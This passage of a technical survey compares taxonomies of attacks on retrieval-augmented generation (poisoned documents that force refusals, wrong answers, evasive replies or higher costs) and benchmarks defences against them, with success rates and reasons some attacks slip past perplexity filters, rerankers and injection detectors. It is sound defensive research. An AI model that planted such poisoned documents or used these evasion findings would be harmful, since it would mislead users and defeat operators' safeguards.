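Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks first by the attacker's goal. An availability attack disrupts other people's "timely and consistent access" to a system's outputs or functions. An integrity attack makes the system work against its intended purpose and produce output that suits the attacker. The other goals are to compromise privacy and to enable misuse by getting around restrictions on what the system may produce. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy because one technique can serve several goals.

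As worded, the definitions of availability and integrity overlap. A successful blocker document denies visitors an answer, but it also makes the system produce the output the attacker wanted. In a slide presentation, Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, defines integrity violations more narrowly as causing incorrect output, a definition that excludes an ordinary "I don't know".

The word "timely" matters for inference cost attacks because it means a long delay can count against availability even if the answer is right. Vassilev and colleagues' diagram of attacks on generative AI lists "increased computation" under availability. Their index of the same attacks omits it, and has an energy and latency entry only for predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast). The omission may be accidental, since the taxonomy's web page lists an unspecified error on that page of the index.

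Xu and colleagues define availability attacks as those that make a system refuse or fail to answer legitimate questions. This definition excludes an attack that leaves answers correct but raises resource costs tenfold. However, they recommend that future studies report resource costs under availability, so they apparently regard these costs as part of it. Their definition needs a small addition to cover attacks that only raise costs.

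Tran and colleagues classify attacks by three objectives, accuracy, fairness and privacy, with no category for availability. They list MutedRAG as a targeted accuracy attack, which they define as one that induces an incorrect output the attacker wants. This is a poor fit, because a system that refuses to give a ferry time hasn't given a wrong one. Their reference list doesn't include the jamming study.

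Arzanipour and colleagues mention confidentiality and integrity in their conclusion, but not availability. The poisoning attacker in their model wants either to cause harmful, misleading or false output or to force specific content, such as a brand name, into the response. A refusal might count as specific content if the attacker dictates its wording, but Arzanipour and colleagues don't discuss refusals as an aim. Their examples are phrases, brand mentions and fabricated claims.

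OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) ranks risks rather than attackers' goals, and none of its ten categories is availability. The nearest is unbounded consumption, which grew out of an older category for denial of service, according to Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. The 2025 edition widened it to include "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the operator's computing bill. Invicti, a security company, reports that the category rose from tenth place to sixth in 2026 and now focuses on draining the resources of reasoning models and on cost asymmetry, where an attacker can spend little and make the operator spend a lot.

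A blocker document fits this category badly because a short refusal uses almost no resources. Three other categories in SC Media's list of the ten might cover it: prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and vector and embedding weaknesses. Which one applies may depend on how the document works. Prompt injection is a natural choice for MutedRAG, whose documents contain an instruction, but less so for TabooRAG, whose documents only describe an invented risk.

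### Five cases in eight schemes

The next table shows how each scheme classifies five outcomes of an attack on the ferry question. In every case, the attacker has added a document to the knowledge base. Entries in italics are inferences from a scheme's definitions, and the rest follow its own examples or wording.

| Scheme | Chosen wrong answer | Refusal from a blocker | Refusal only if the question contains "ferry" | Evasive answer | Correct answer at ten times the cost |
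|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Targeted poisoning | Denial of service | Trigger-based denial of service | *No place* | *No place* |
| Li and colleagues | Misleading | Blocking | *Blocking* | *No clear place* | *No place* |
| Liang and colleagues | Conflict | Denial of service | Denial of service | Conflict, if contradictory passages caused it | *No place* |
| Arzanipour and colleagues | Poisoning | *Poisoning, with no matching aim* | *Trigger-based poisoning, with no matching aim* | *Poisoning, if the answer is misleading* | *Poisoning, with no matching aim* |
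| Xu and colleagues | Integrity, fixed target | Availability, fixed target | Availability, aggregate target | *Availability* | *Unclear* |
| Tran and colleagues | Targeted accuracy | Targeted accuracy | *Targeted accuracy, as a backdoor* | *Accuracy, if the answer contains falsehoods* | *No place* |
| Vassilev and colleagues | *Integrity* | *Availability, and arguably integrity* | *Availability, and arguably integrity* | *Availability and integrity* | Availability |
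| OWASP | *Misinformation, poisoning or prompt injection* | *No single category* | *No single category* | *No single category* | Unbounded consumption |

All eight schemes can classify an attack that produces a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Five distinguish this from causing a refusal, which they treat either as a separate class or as harm to a separate property. Tran and colleagues combine the two, while Arzanipour and colleagues and OWASP have no obvious category for a refusal. Under Arzanipour and colleagues' formal definition, all five cases are the same kind of success, because the retriever only has to return a poisoned document.

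The classifications differ most on the evasive answer. Suppose the system replies that different sources give 20:45, 21:30 and 22:00, and recommends phoning the harbour. Xu and colleagues' definition counts this as a failure to answer, but Zhang and colleagues' formula excludes it because the response has to match a refusal. Liang and colleagues would classify the reply by its cause, so it would have no clear place in their scheme if the attacker had produced it by claiming that the council's records were incomplete. Tran and colleagues might classify it as an accuracy attack because two of the times are invented.

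Only the NIST and OWASP schemes, which cover AI systems in general, have a clear category for attacks that leave the answer correct but make it slower and more expensive to produce. The schemes designed for RAG mostly classify attacks by what the response contains. In this example, the response is 21:30 both before and after the attack, which increases only the token count, the delay and the bill.

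### Grouping by method or by harm

Grouping attacks by method puts blocker documents among the poisoning attacks, which is accurate because the attacker adds a document, but it can hide the loss of service. In their summary of benchmarks, Tran and colleagues list both SafeRAG and RAG Security Bench as tests of corpus poisoning and don't mention that both include denial of service. An operator who used that summary to plan tests for a compliance tool might check for false answers but not for missing ones.

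Xu and colleagues found that evaluations rarely treat availability as a "first-class target" and usually include it as one task in a larger set of poisoning tests. Three of the 15 evaluation studies they reviewed cover availability, and all three also cover integrity.

Their literature search may have added slightly to the imbalance. A paper's title or abstract had to include at least one term from a long list, which has "integrity" and "confidential" but not "availability", "refusal" or "denial of service". The search probably missed few papers on blocker documents, because most would contain "attack", which is also on the list. It may have missed more work on accidental refusals, and the screening instructions excluded ordinary abstention.

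Grouping attacks by harm distinguishes availability attacks from others, but it separates attacks that use mostly the same methods. Black-box PoisonedRAG and the jamming search get their documents retrieved in the same way, and UniC-RAG would fall into two groups because it can insert links or cause refusals. If an operator assigned wrong answers to one team and refusals to another, both teams would have to study the same ways of getting a document retrieved.

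Sorting attacks by harm can also obscure what a method can do. Li and colleagues list AuthChain only as a misleading attack. But when they gave it a refusal as its goal, it blocked far more HotpotQA questions on GPT-5.2 than MutedRAG or the jamming search, two of the three attacks on their blocking list. Testing a system against only those three would have missed AuthChain's ability to block answers.

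It is better to label the method and the harm separately, as Xu and colleagues do. Under their scheme, PoisonedRAG and MutedRAG share an attack surface but have different objectives. They also allow secondary labels, so an evasive answer with invented ferry times can be labeled mainly an availability harm and secondarily an integrity harm.

Xu and colleagues assign these labels according to what each paper measured, so the labels can miss effects that a paper did not measure. If Liu and colleagues had counted only tokens in their study of inference costs, their attack would have been labeled an availability attack, with no indication that it also altered answers.

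## Whether the same defences stop both kinds of attack

RAG Security Bench gives the most direct comparison, because Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on one system and tested seven defences against each attack. GPT-4o mini generated the answers, and the Contriever retriever returned five texts per question, ranked by cosine similarity.

On Natural Questions, the seven wrong-answer attacks succeeded on 51% to 97% of questions and the three plain refusal attacks on 59% to 87%. The two kinds of attack were tested on different sets of 100 questions. Before any attack, the system answered 82% of the first set correctly and 99% of the second, probably because the second set left out questions that the system already refused. The comparison is therefore rough, but neither kind of attack looks clearly harder.

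### Adding more correct texts

Repeating the correct answer in the knowledge base works better against refusal attacks than against wrong-answer attacks. When Zhang and colleagues added five correct texts per question, the refusal attacks succeeded on 1% to 5% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset. The success rates of six of the wrong-answer attacks also fell, to between 4% and 16%. The exception was the second version of CorruptRAG, which uses a passage written by a language model to dismiss the correct answer as outdated. It still succeeded on 50% of questions, and on 20% with thirty added texts per question.

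Part of the fall comes from retrieval, since the new texts push poisoned ones out of the top five. But even attacks that kept a similar number of places had very different results. The next table uses the expanded versions of HotpotQA and SQuAD, a benchmark of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages. The average number of places follows from the published retrieval scores:

| Attack | HotpotQA: places out of five | HotpotQA: success | SQuAD: places out of five | SQuAD: success |
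|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (wrong answer) | 2.5 | 20% | 2.2 | 21% |
| CorruptRAG, second version (wrong answer) | 1.8 | 47% | 2.6 | 65% |
| Blockers written by a language model (refusal) | 2.0 | 10% | 2.3 | 13% |

With roughly two poisoned texts in the prompt, the blockers were the least effective attack and CorruptRAG was the most effective. A ferry timetable refutes a page that says the ferry time is unavailable, but a page that says the timetable has changed can still mislead the model when several copies of the old one are present, because it explains why they exist. Repeating important facts is therefore a good defence against refusals that cite missing information, but less reliable against a well-made falsehood.

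It may not work against invented risks either. When Li and colleagues put every relevant passage in the prompt, TabooRAG's documents still stopped GPT-5.2 from answering most questions.

### Why the written blockers did so well

On the original Natural Questions dataset, the benchmark's model-written blockers caused refusals 87% of the time. The jamming study also tested blockers made this way on Natural Questions, with the same retriever and a similar target refusal, but they succeeded on 20% to 53% of questions, depending on the model.

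The likeliest reason is the number of texts. Shafran and colleagues added one blocker per question, so the other four documents were clean. The number in RAG Security Bench follows from its retrieval measure, F1. If the attacker adds M texts for a question and r of them reach the five places, then

F1 = 2r / (5 + M)

A single added text can't score above 0.33, and a score of 1.00 requires five added texts that all reach the prompt. The model-written blockers scored 1.00 on HotpotQA, so there were five per question. On Natural Questions they scored 0.83, so they filled just over four of the five places on average. The generator therefore received very little other retrieved text on either dataset.

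The wording of the system prompt can't explain the difference, because the jamming study's prompt offers "I don't know" as a reply and the benchmark's doesn't, which should make refusals rarer in the benchmark. The choice of model may matter. Li and colleagues also used five documents when they gave PoisonedRAG a refusal as its target, but blocked only 24% to 57% of questions on newer models.

As in the jamming study, extra texts didn't make the blockers created by trial-and-error search more effective. In the benchmark, these blockers succeeded on 59% of queries from Natural Questions, within the 34% to 67% range for single blockers in the original study with Contriever.

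The defence results below therefore apply to a system whose prompt is mostly poisoned. Some defences might do better against a single poisoned document, while those that look for groups of similar texts might do worse.

### Defences that rely on the model's own knowledge

Four of the seven defences change how the system uses the texts it retrieves:

- InstructRAG has the model explain how its answer follows from the texts and judge whether they are useful. If they aren't, the model answers from its own knowledge.
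- AstuteRAG has the model write a passage from memory, merge it with the retrieved texts, and answer from the result.
- RobustRAG has the model answer from each text separately, then builds a final answer from the keywords that rank highest across those answers.
- TrustRAG sorts the retrieved texts into clusters, discards those that look poisoned, and has the model answer from the remaining texts and its own knowledge.

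These are the attack success rates on Natural Questions:

| Attack | No defence | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, PoisonedRAG | 62% | 57% | 58% | 31% | 5% |
| Wrong answer, injected instruction | 94% | 41% | 42% | 28% | 3% |
| Wrong answer, CorruptRAG's second version | 88% | 62% | 69% | 26% | 4% |
| Refusal, injected instruction | 85% | 7% | 8% | 53% | 1% |
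| Refusal, written by a model | 87% | 0% | 1% | 11% | 1% |
| Refusal, made by search | 59% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that changes to prompting and retrieval are effective against denial of service but offer limited protection against targeted poisoning. This fits the results for InstructRAG and AstuteRAG well, but not those for RobustRAG or paraphrasing. RobustRAG cut wrong answers far more than InstructRAG and AstuteRAG did, yet injected refusals still worked on more than half of the questions. Paraphrasing, which the benchmark puts in the same category, barely affected either kind of attack on this dataset.

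InstructRAG and AstuteRAG probably stop refusals because the model can already answer many of the questions from its training. A blocker document contains no competing answer, so the model can use the one it learned. Knowledge poisoning introduces a false answer that conflicts with the learned one, and when four or five texts repeat it, the model often gives the false answer.

If this explanation is right, the defences should be much weaker on private or local information. GPT-4o mini's training data may include how many seasons a television series had, but it is unlikely to include when the last boat leaves a small island on a Saturday. Without that information, the model can only guess or refuse to answer, which is what the attacker wanted.

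The benchmark's accuracy figures suggest that guessing is a real cost. For the model-written blockers, they divide the responses as follows:

| Defence | Natural Questions: refused | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: neither | HotpotQA: refused | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 13% | 0% | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| InstructRAG | 0% | 78% | 22% | 3% | 73% | 24% |
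| AstuteRAG | 1% | 73% | 26% | 11% | 60% | 29% |
| RobustRAG | 11% | 78% | 11% | 22% | 59% | 19% |
| TrustRAG | 1% | 74% | 25% | 0% | 60% | 40% |

The responses in the "neither" columns are presumably mostly wrong answers. The clean system answered 98% or 99% of these questions correctly, so InstructRAG restored most of the lost answers but replaced many of the others with errors. The attack failed completely on Natural Questions by the benchmark's measure, but about a fifth of users would still not have received the right answer, and they might not have known it, unlike users who get a refusal. On SQuAD, whose questions concern details of particular passages, "neither" rose to 44% with InstructRAG.

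TrustRAG has the best success rates against both kinds of attack, partly because it discards documents. Zhang and colleagues examined its logs and found that it often discarded every retrieved text, even when all of them were genuine. In most settings its accuracy was more than 20% below that of an undefended system that was not under attack. The clearest example is the version of Natural Questions with added correct texts, where the defence reduced accuracy far more than the attack did. Under attack by search-made blockers, the system answered 98% of questions correctly without a defence and 74% with TrustRAG.

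A related approach is to retrieve only when necessary. FLARE, one of six more complex RAG designs in the benchmark, has the model answer from memory first and retrieves documents only if the model's confidence is low. Zhang and colleagues found it strongly resistant to poisoning, since a document that the system never retrieves can't influence the answer. Again, this helps only with questions that the model can already answer.

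### Perplexity and other filters

Perplexity measures how unnatural a text looks to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | earlier tokens) )

where p(x_i | earlier tokens) is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/16, the perplexity would be 16, as though it had to pick each token from 16 equally likely options. Ordinary prose is fairly predictable, so its perplexity is low, and gibberish has a high one. A filter discards texts above some threshold.

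Shafran and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to measure the perplexity of 250 clean documents from Natural Questions and about 680 blocker documents they had made by search. The blockers averaged 291 and the clean documents 16, so a perplexity filter can separate them well. Their embedded instructions didn't have unusually high perplexity, because people write instructions in ordinary sentences.

The documents behind DEJA, the attack that causes evasive answers, also read like normal prose. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues measured how well perplexity separates them from clean text with the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned document has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect filter would score 1 and a coin toss 0.5:

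| Benchmark | Clean documents, mean perplexity | DEJA documents, mean perplexity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

On FiQA, the financial benchmark, the poisoned documents were usually more natural than the genuine ones. A filter that discarded unusually fluent texts instead would catch many of them, but it would also remove the best-written financial documents. Li and colleagues similarly found that TabooRAG's perplexity scores overlapped with those of clean text, while the scores of MutedRAG and the search-made blockers differed noticeably.

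In RAG Security Bench, the perplexity filter barely changed attack success rates on Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG went from 62% to 60% and the model-written blockers from 87% to 88%. The search-made blockers rose from 59% to 63%, even though Shafran and colleagues had found them easy to detect. The filter worked better on MS-MARCO, where it cut the success rate of search-made blockers from 35% to 18%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the filter's weakness to the variety of texts in a large collection, which makes it hard to choose a reliable threshold. Wikipedia contains lists, tables, formulas and foreign names, all of which can have high perplexity, and a threshold loose enough to keep them may also let blockers through.

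The benchmark's other filter, which flags texts with unusually long embedding vectors, had almost no effect on either kind of attack. This is a rather unfair test, because long vectors have no advantage under cosine similarity. The filter might be more useful in systems that rank by dot product.

Both filters check only how a document was made, so a fluent document passes equally easily whether its purpose is to cause a false answer or to prevent an answer.

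### Rewording the question

Some systems rewrite the user's question before retrieval. In the jamming study, this cut the success of single search-made blockers to at most 16%.

The defence can also harm a system that nobody is attacking. Shafran and colleagues found that, depending on the model, rewording made the clean system stop answering 5% to 14% of questions and start answering another 6% to 10%. In one case, rewording translated a question about why people celebrate Holi "in Hindi" into Hindi, and Llama 2 7B misread it as a question about Passover.

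Rewording the question did much less against documents that influence the model through their meaning. DEJA's rate of soft failures fell from 97% to 91% on Natural Questions and by even less on HotpotQA, and the retriever still returned its documents for over 93% of reworded questions. TabooRAG's success rate fell from 68.5% to 43.8% on MS-MARCO but hardly changed on the other two benchmarks.

Wrong-answer attacks were about as resistant to rewording. In RAG Security Bench, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions with or without it, and the success rate of the first version of CorruptRAG rose from 89% to 96%. Refusal attacks didn't weaken much there either, and even the search-made blockers fell only from 59% to 55%, whereas they dropped steeply in the jamming study. With most of the five places in the prompt poisoned, a blocker may succeed just by keeping the answer out, whether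 or not its tokens still work as intended.

A system may reword questions as a normal part of handling a conversation. Zhang and colleagues simulated five-turn conversations in which the last question referred back to earlier ones, and the system rewrote it as a complete question before retrieval. The attacks became less effective, which the researchers attribute to the retriever finding fewer of the poisoned texts.

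Shafran and colleagues also tried paraphrasing the blockers themselves, which replaced most of the gibberish with natural text and cut jamming to under 10%. An operator using this defence would have to rewrite every document in the knowledge base, which is expensive and could introduce errors into genuine documents.

### Retrieving more documents

Retrieving more documents (a larger k) should dilute a single poisoned document with clean ones. When Shafran and colleagues raised k from 3 to 10, jamming by blocker documents made through search fell from 72% to 26% on Vicuna 7B, but only from 60% to 51% on Llama 2 7B. Some of the longer prompts did not fit in these models' context windows.

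The same change did not make DEJA less effective. When k increased from 4 to 10, soft failures rose from 97% to 99% on Llama 2 7B and from 86% to 92% on Mistral 7B. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the models' attention favours the poisoned document regardless of how much text surrounds it. They tested on Natural Questions, where few of the extra documents are likely to contain the answer, so the added text may have done little to counter the invented doubts.

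TabooRAG also became more effective as k grew. Its document was not in the top five results for about 18% of Natural Questions and 29% of MS-MARCO questions, so retrieving more documents probably makes it more likely to reach the prompt.

RAG Security Bench points to the same limit for both aims. On the original Natural Questions, most attacks stayed effective at every k because the extra texts were mostly irrelevant. On the versions with added correct texts, a larger k brought in more poisoned texts but didn't make most attacks more successful. Both versions of CorruptRAG were again exceptions, as a larger k made them more successful on the medium-sized expansion. The effect of a larger k depends on how many of the additional documents contain the answer.

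Better ranking may not help either. A reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved documents, promotes those that closely address the question, and the attacker's document is written to do so. Li and colleagues tested TabooRAG on systems with a reranker and on systems that combine keyword search with embeddings. On Natural Questions, its success rate on GPT-5.2 was 76% with plain embedding search, 84% with combined search and 90% with one of the two rerankers. With the other reranker, it stayed at 76% to 78%.

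### Training models to ignore injected instructions

StruQ and SecAlign are methods of fine-tuning a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text. Both put the operator's instructions and the retrieved text in separate parts of the prompt. StruQ trains the model to give the proper response even when the text contains an injected instruction. SecAlign also trains it to avoid responses that obey the injected instruction.

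Shafran and colleagues tested both on three small models with 20 questions, so each question is worth five percentage points. These are the jamming rates for refusals that cite a lack of information:

| Model | Attack | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Embedded instruction | 45% | 60% | 5% |
| Llama 7B | Search | 60% | 80% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | Embedded instruction | 55% | 15% | 5% |
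| Llama 3 8B | Search | 35% | 40% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Embedded instruction | 70% | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | Search | 35% | 50% | 5% |

Shafran and colleagues say that StruQ defeats instruction injection. This is true for the two newer models, but on Llama 7B the attack became slightly more successful. They also note that StruQ made the blockers made by search more successful, which happened in most of their settings. SecAlign was much more effective, keeping the success rate of both attacks at 20% or less across all three types of refusal. However, it may also make a model ignore legitimate instructions, as its developers acknowledge.

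The experiment doesn't test attacks meant to cause wrong answers. Training of this kind should also help against documents that contain instructions to give a false answer, but probably not against documents that contain only claims. Attacks with either aim can use documents of the second kind, as PoisonedRAG does with ordinary passages to cause wrong answers and TabooRAG does to cause refusals.

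Models can evidently become more resistant to false content too. Zhang and colleagues compared ten models as generators and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted poisoning much better than the others, especially when the attacker wanted a specific wrong answer, but they don't identify why.

### Screening documents and checking refusals

An operator can inspect documents when someone uploads them, or wait until the retriever selects them for a question. Li and colleagues tried both against TabooRAG, along with a second check of any refusal. The results are for GPT-5.2:

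| Defence | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Injection detector on retrieved documents | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
| Relevance filter on retrieved documents | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| Plausibility check at upload | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Fake-news classifier at upload | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |
| Second check of refusals | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |

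The fake-news classifier did best, but it had almost no effect on MS-MARCO. Li and colleagues think this is because MS-MARCO's varied web questions lead to attack documents that look less like news. Filtering by relevance is inherently difficult because the attacker wrote the document to be relevant.

Filtering the retrieved documents sometimes made matters worse. The injection detector, Meta's Prompt-Guard, examined every passage in the prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that it could remove genuine passages and miss the blocker, leaving the model with less evidence against the invented risk.

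Prompt-Guard was more useful at upload, at least against cruder attacks. In tests of three attacks aimed at causing refusals, on HotpotQA with GPT-5.2, it cut the success rate of the search-made blockers from 25.2% to 6.5% and that of PoisonedRAG from 43.1% to 15.4%. The search-made blockers contain no instructions, so the detector must be responding to other features of the text. AuthChain, which builds a chain of false evidence, fell only from 58.5% to 55.4%. This gives some reason to expect that an injection detector would also miss false evidence written to support a wrong answer, but that is an inference from AuthChain's method.

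In the upload test, Li and colleagues screened only new documents. The success rates therefore don't measure how many honest contributions the detector would reject, which a review site or a wiki would need to know before adopting it.

Rechecking refusals is the only defence in the table that cannot help against wrong answers, because a wrong answer such as "18:00" wouldn't trigger it. It would also miss evasive replies and correct answers that take ten times as long to produce. Even against refusals, which it was designed for, it recovered very few answers. Li and colleagues explain that the blocker supplies a plausible safety reason for refusing, so the refusal still looks justified when checked again.

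Checking the content of an answer has a similar weakness. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues report that DEJA remained effective against three such checks: Self-RAG, in which a model critiques its own retrieval and output; chain-of-verification, in which it tests its draft with further questions; and citation checking. If a poisoned page states that official sources disagree about the ferry, or gives a false departure time, an answer that repeats the claim has a source. Checking for support in the retrieved documents is therefore a weak safeguard against either kind of attack when the attacker wrote one of them.

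### Abstaining or answering

When documents conflict, a cautious system can decline to answer. This protects users from falsehoods but makes it easier for an attacker to silence the system. Suppose the retriever returns several pages that give a time for the last ferry, and the true pages give 21:30 and the false ones 18:00. Three simple rules would produce these results:

| Rule | One true page, one false | Three true pages, one false | One true page, three false |
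|---|---|---|---|
| Give the most common time, and abstain on a tie | No answer | 21:30 | 18:00 |
| Abstain whenever pages disagree | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Always give a time, using the higher-ranked page on a tie | 21:30 or 18:00 | 21:30 | 18:00 |

The strictest rule never gives the false time in these cases, but a single false page always stops it from answering. The attacker wouldn't need a specially designed blocker, because any contradiction would do. The first rule is a reasonable compromise when there are many true pages, but it fails when there are few.

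RobustRAG works roughly like the first rule, so its results are one way to measure the trade-off. It reduced both kinds of attack on the original benchmarks. On Natural Questions, though, an injected instruction still caused a refusal 53% of the time and a wrong answer 28% of the time. Without a defence, wrong answers were slightly easier to cause than refusals. With InstructRAG, the instruction caused a refusal 7% of the time and a wrong answer 41% of the time. The choice of defence can therefore change which aim is easier for an attacker to achieve.

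The versions with added correct texts are closer to the conditions that RobustRAG is meant for, in which most retrieved texts are genuine. The next table gives the rates there without the defence and with it:

| Expanded benchmark | CorruptRAG's second version: wrong answers | Injected instruction: refusals | Model-written blockers: refusals | Search-made blockers: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
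| Natural Questions | 50% → 8% | 3% → 10% | 5% → 9% | 1% → 10% |
| HotpotQA | 47% → 10% | 0% → 12% | 10% → 14% | 0% → 13% |
| MS-MARCO | 66% → 40% | 0% → 5% | 1% → 5% | 2% → 7% |

RobustRAG greatly reduced the most persistent wrong-answer attack, but refusals became more common in every column of the results. The defence seems to cause most of these extra refusals. In the benchmark's test of Phantom, a trigger-based attack, the retriever returned no poisoned texts on the original Natural Questions, which makes this test a rough control. The system refused none of those questions without a defence and 14% with RobustRAG. One possible cause is that the model replies "I don't know" when it reads a text without the answer on its own, and several such replies can outweigh the reply based on the one text that has the answer.

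This trade-off is a good one for an operator worried about CorruptRAG, at least on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but probably not for one whose users mostly need some answer and whose collection few strangers can edit. The figures show a steady loss of answers whether or not anyone is attacking. They don't show that caution strengthens deliberate refusal attacks, which RobustRAG weakened on the original benchmarks.

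A system could instead report the disagreement, for example by telling the visitor that the council's timetable gives 21:30 and another page gives 18:00. This keeps the true answer visible and lets the visitor judge the sources, but it is also very close to the response that DEJA is designed to produce. The report is useful only if it distinguishes the official timetable from an anonymous page, so the system needs some measure of how much to trust each source. None of the seven defences in RAG Security Bench uses the identity of a document's author.

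Operators can also act after an attack by tracing a bad response to the text that caused it. Zhang and colleagues cite tracing among the detection methods for poisoning but did not test it. In principle, a refusal could be easier to trace than a wrong answer. The operator could rerun the question, leaving out a different document each time. Removing evidence should rarely make a question answerable, so if an answer appears when one document is missing, the operator should inspect that document. With a wrong answer, removing a document might change 18:00 to 21:30, but the operator would still have to find out which time was right. Rerunning the question requires k extra responses for each refusal, and it would probably fail if several blockers reached the prompt together.
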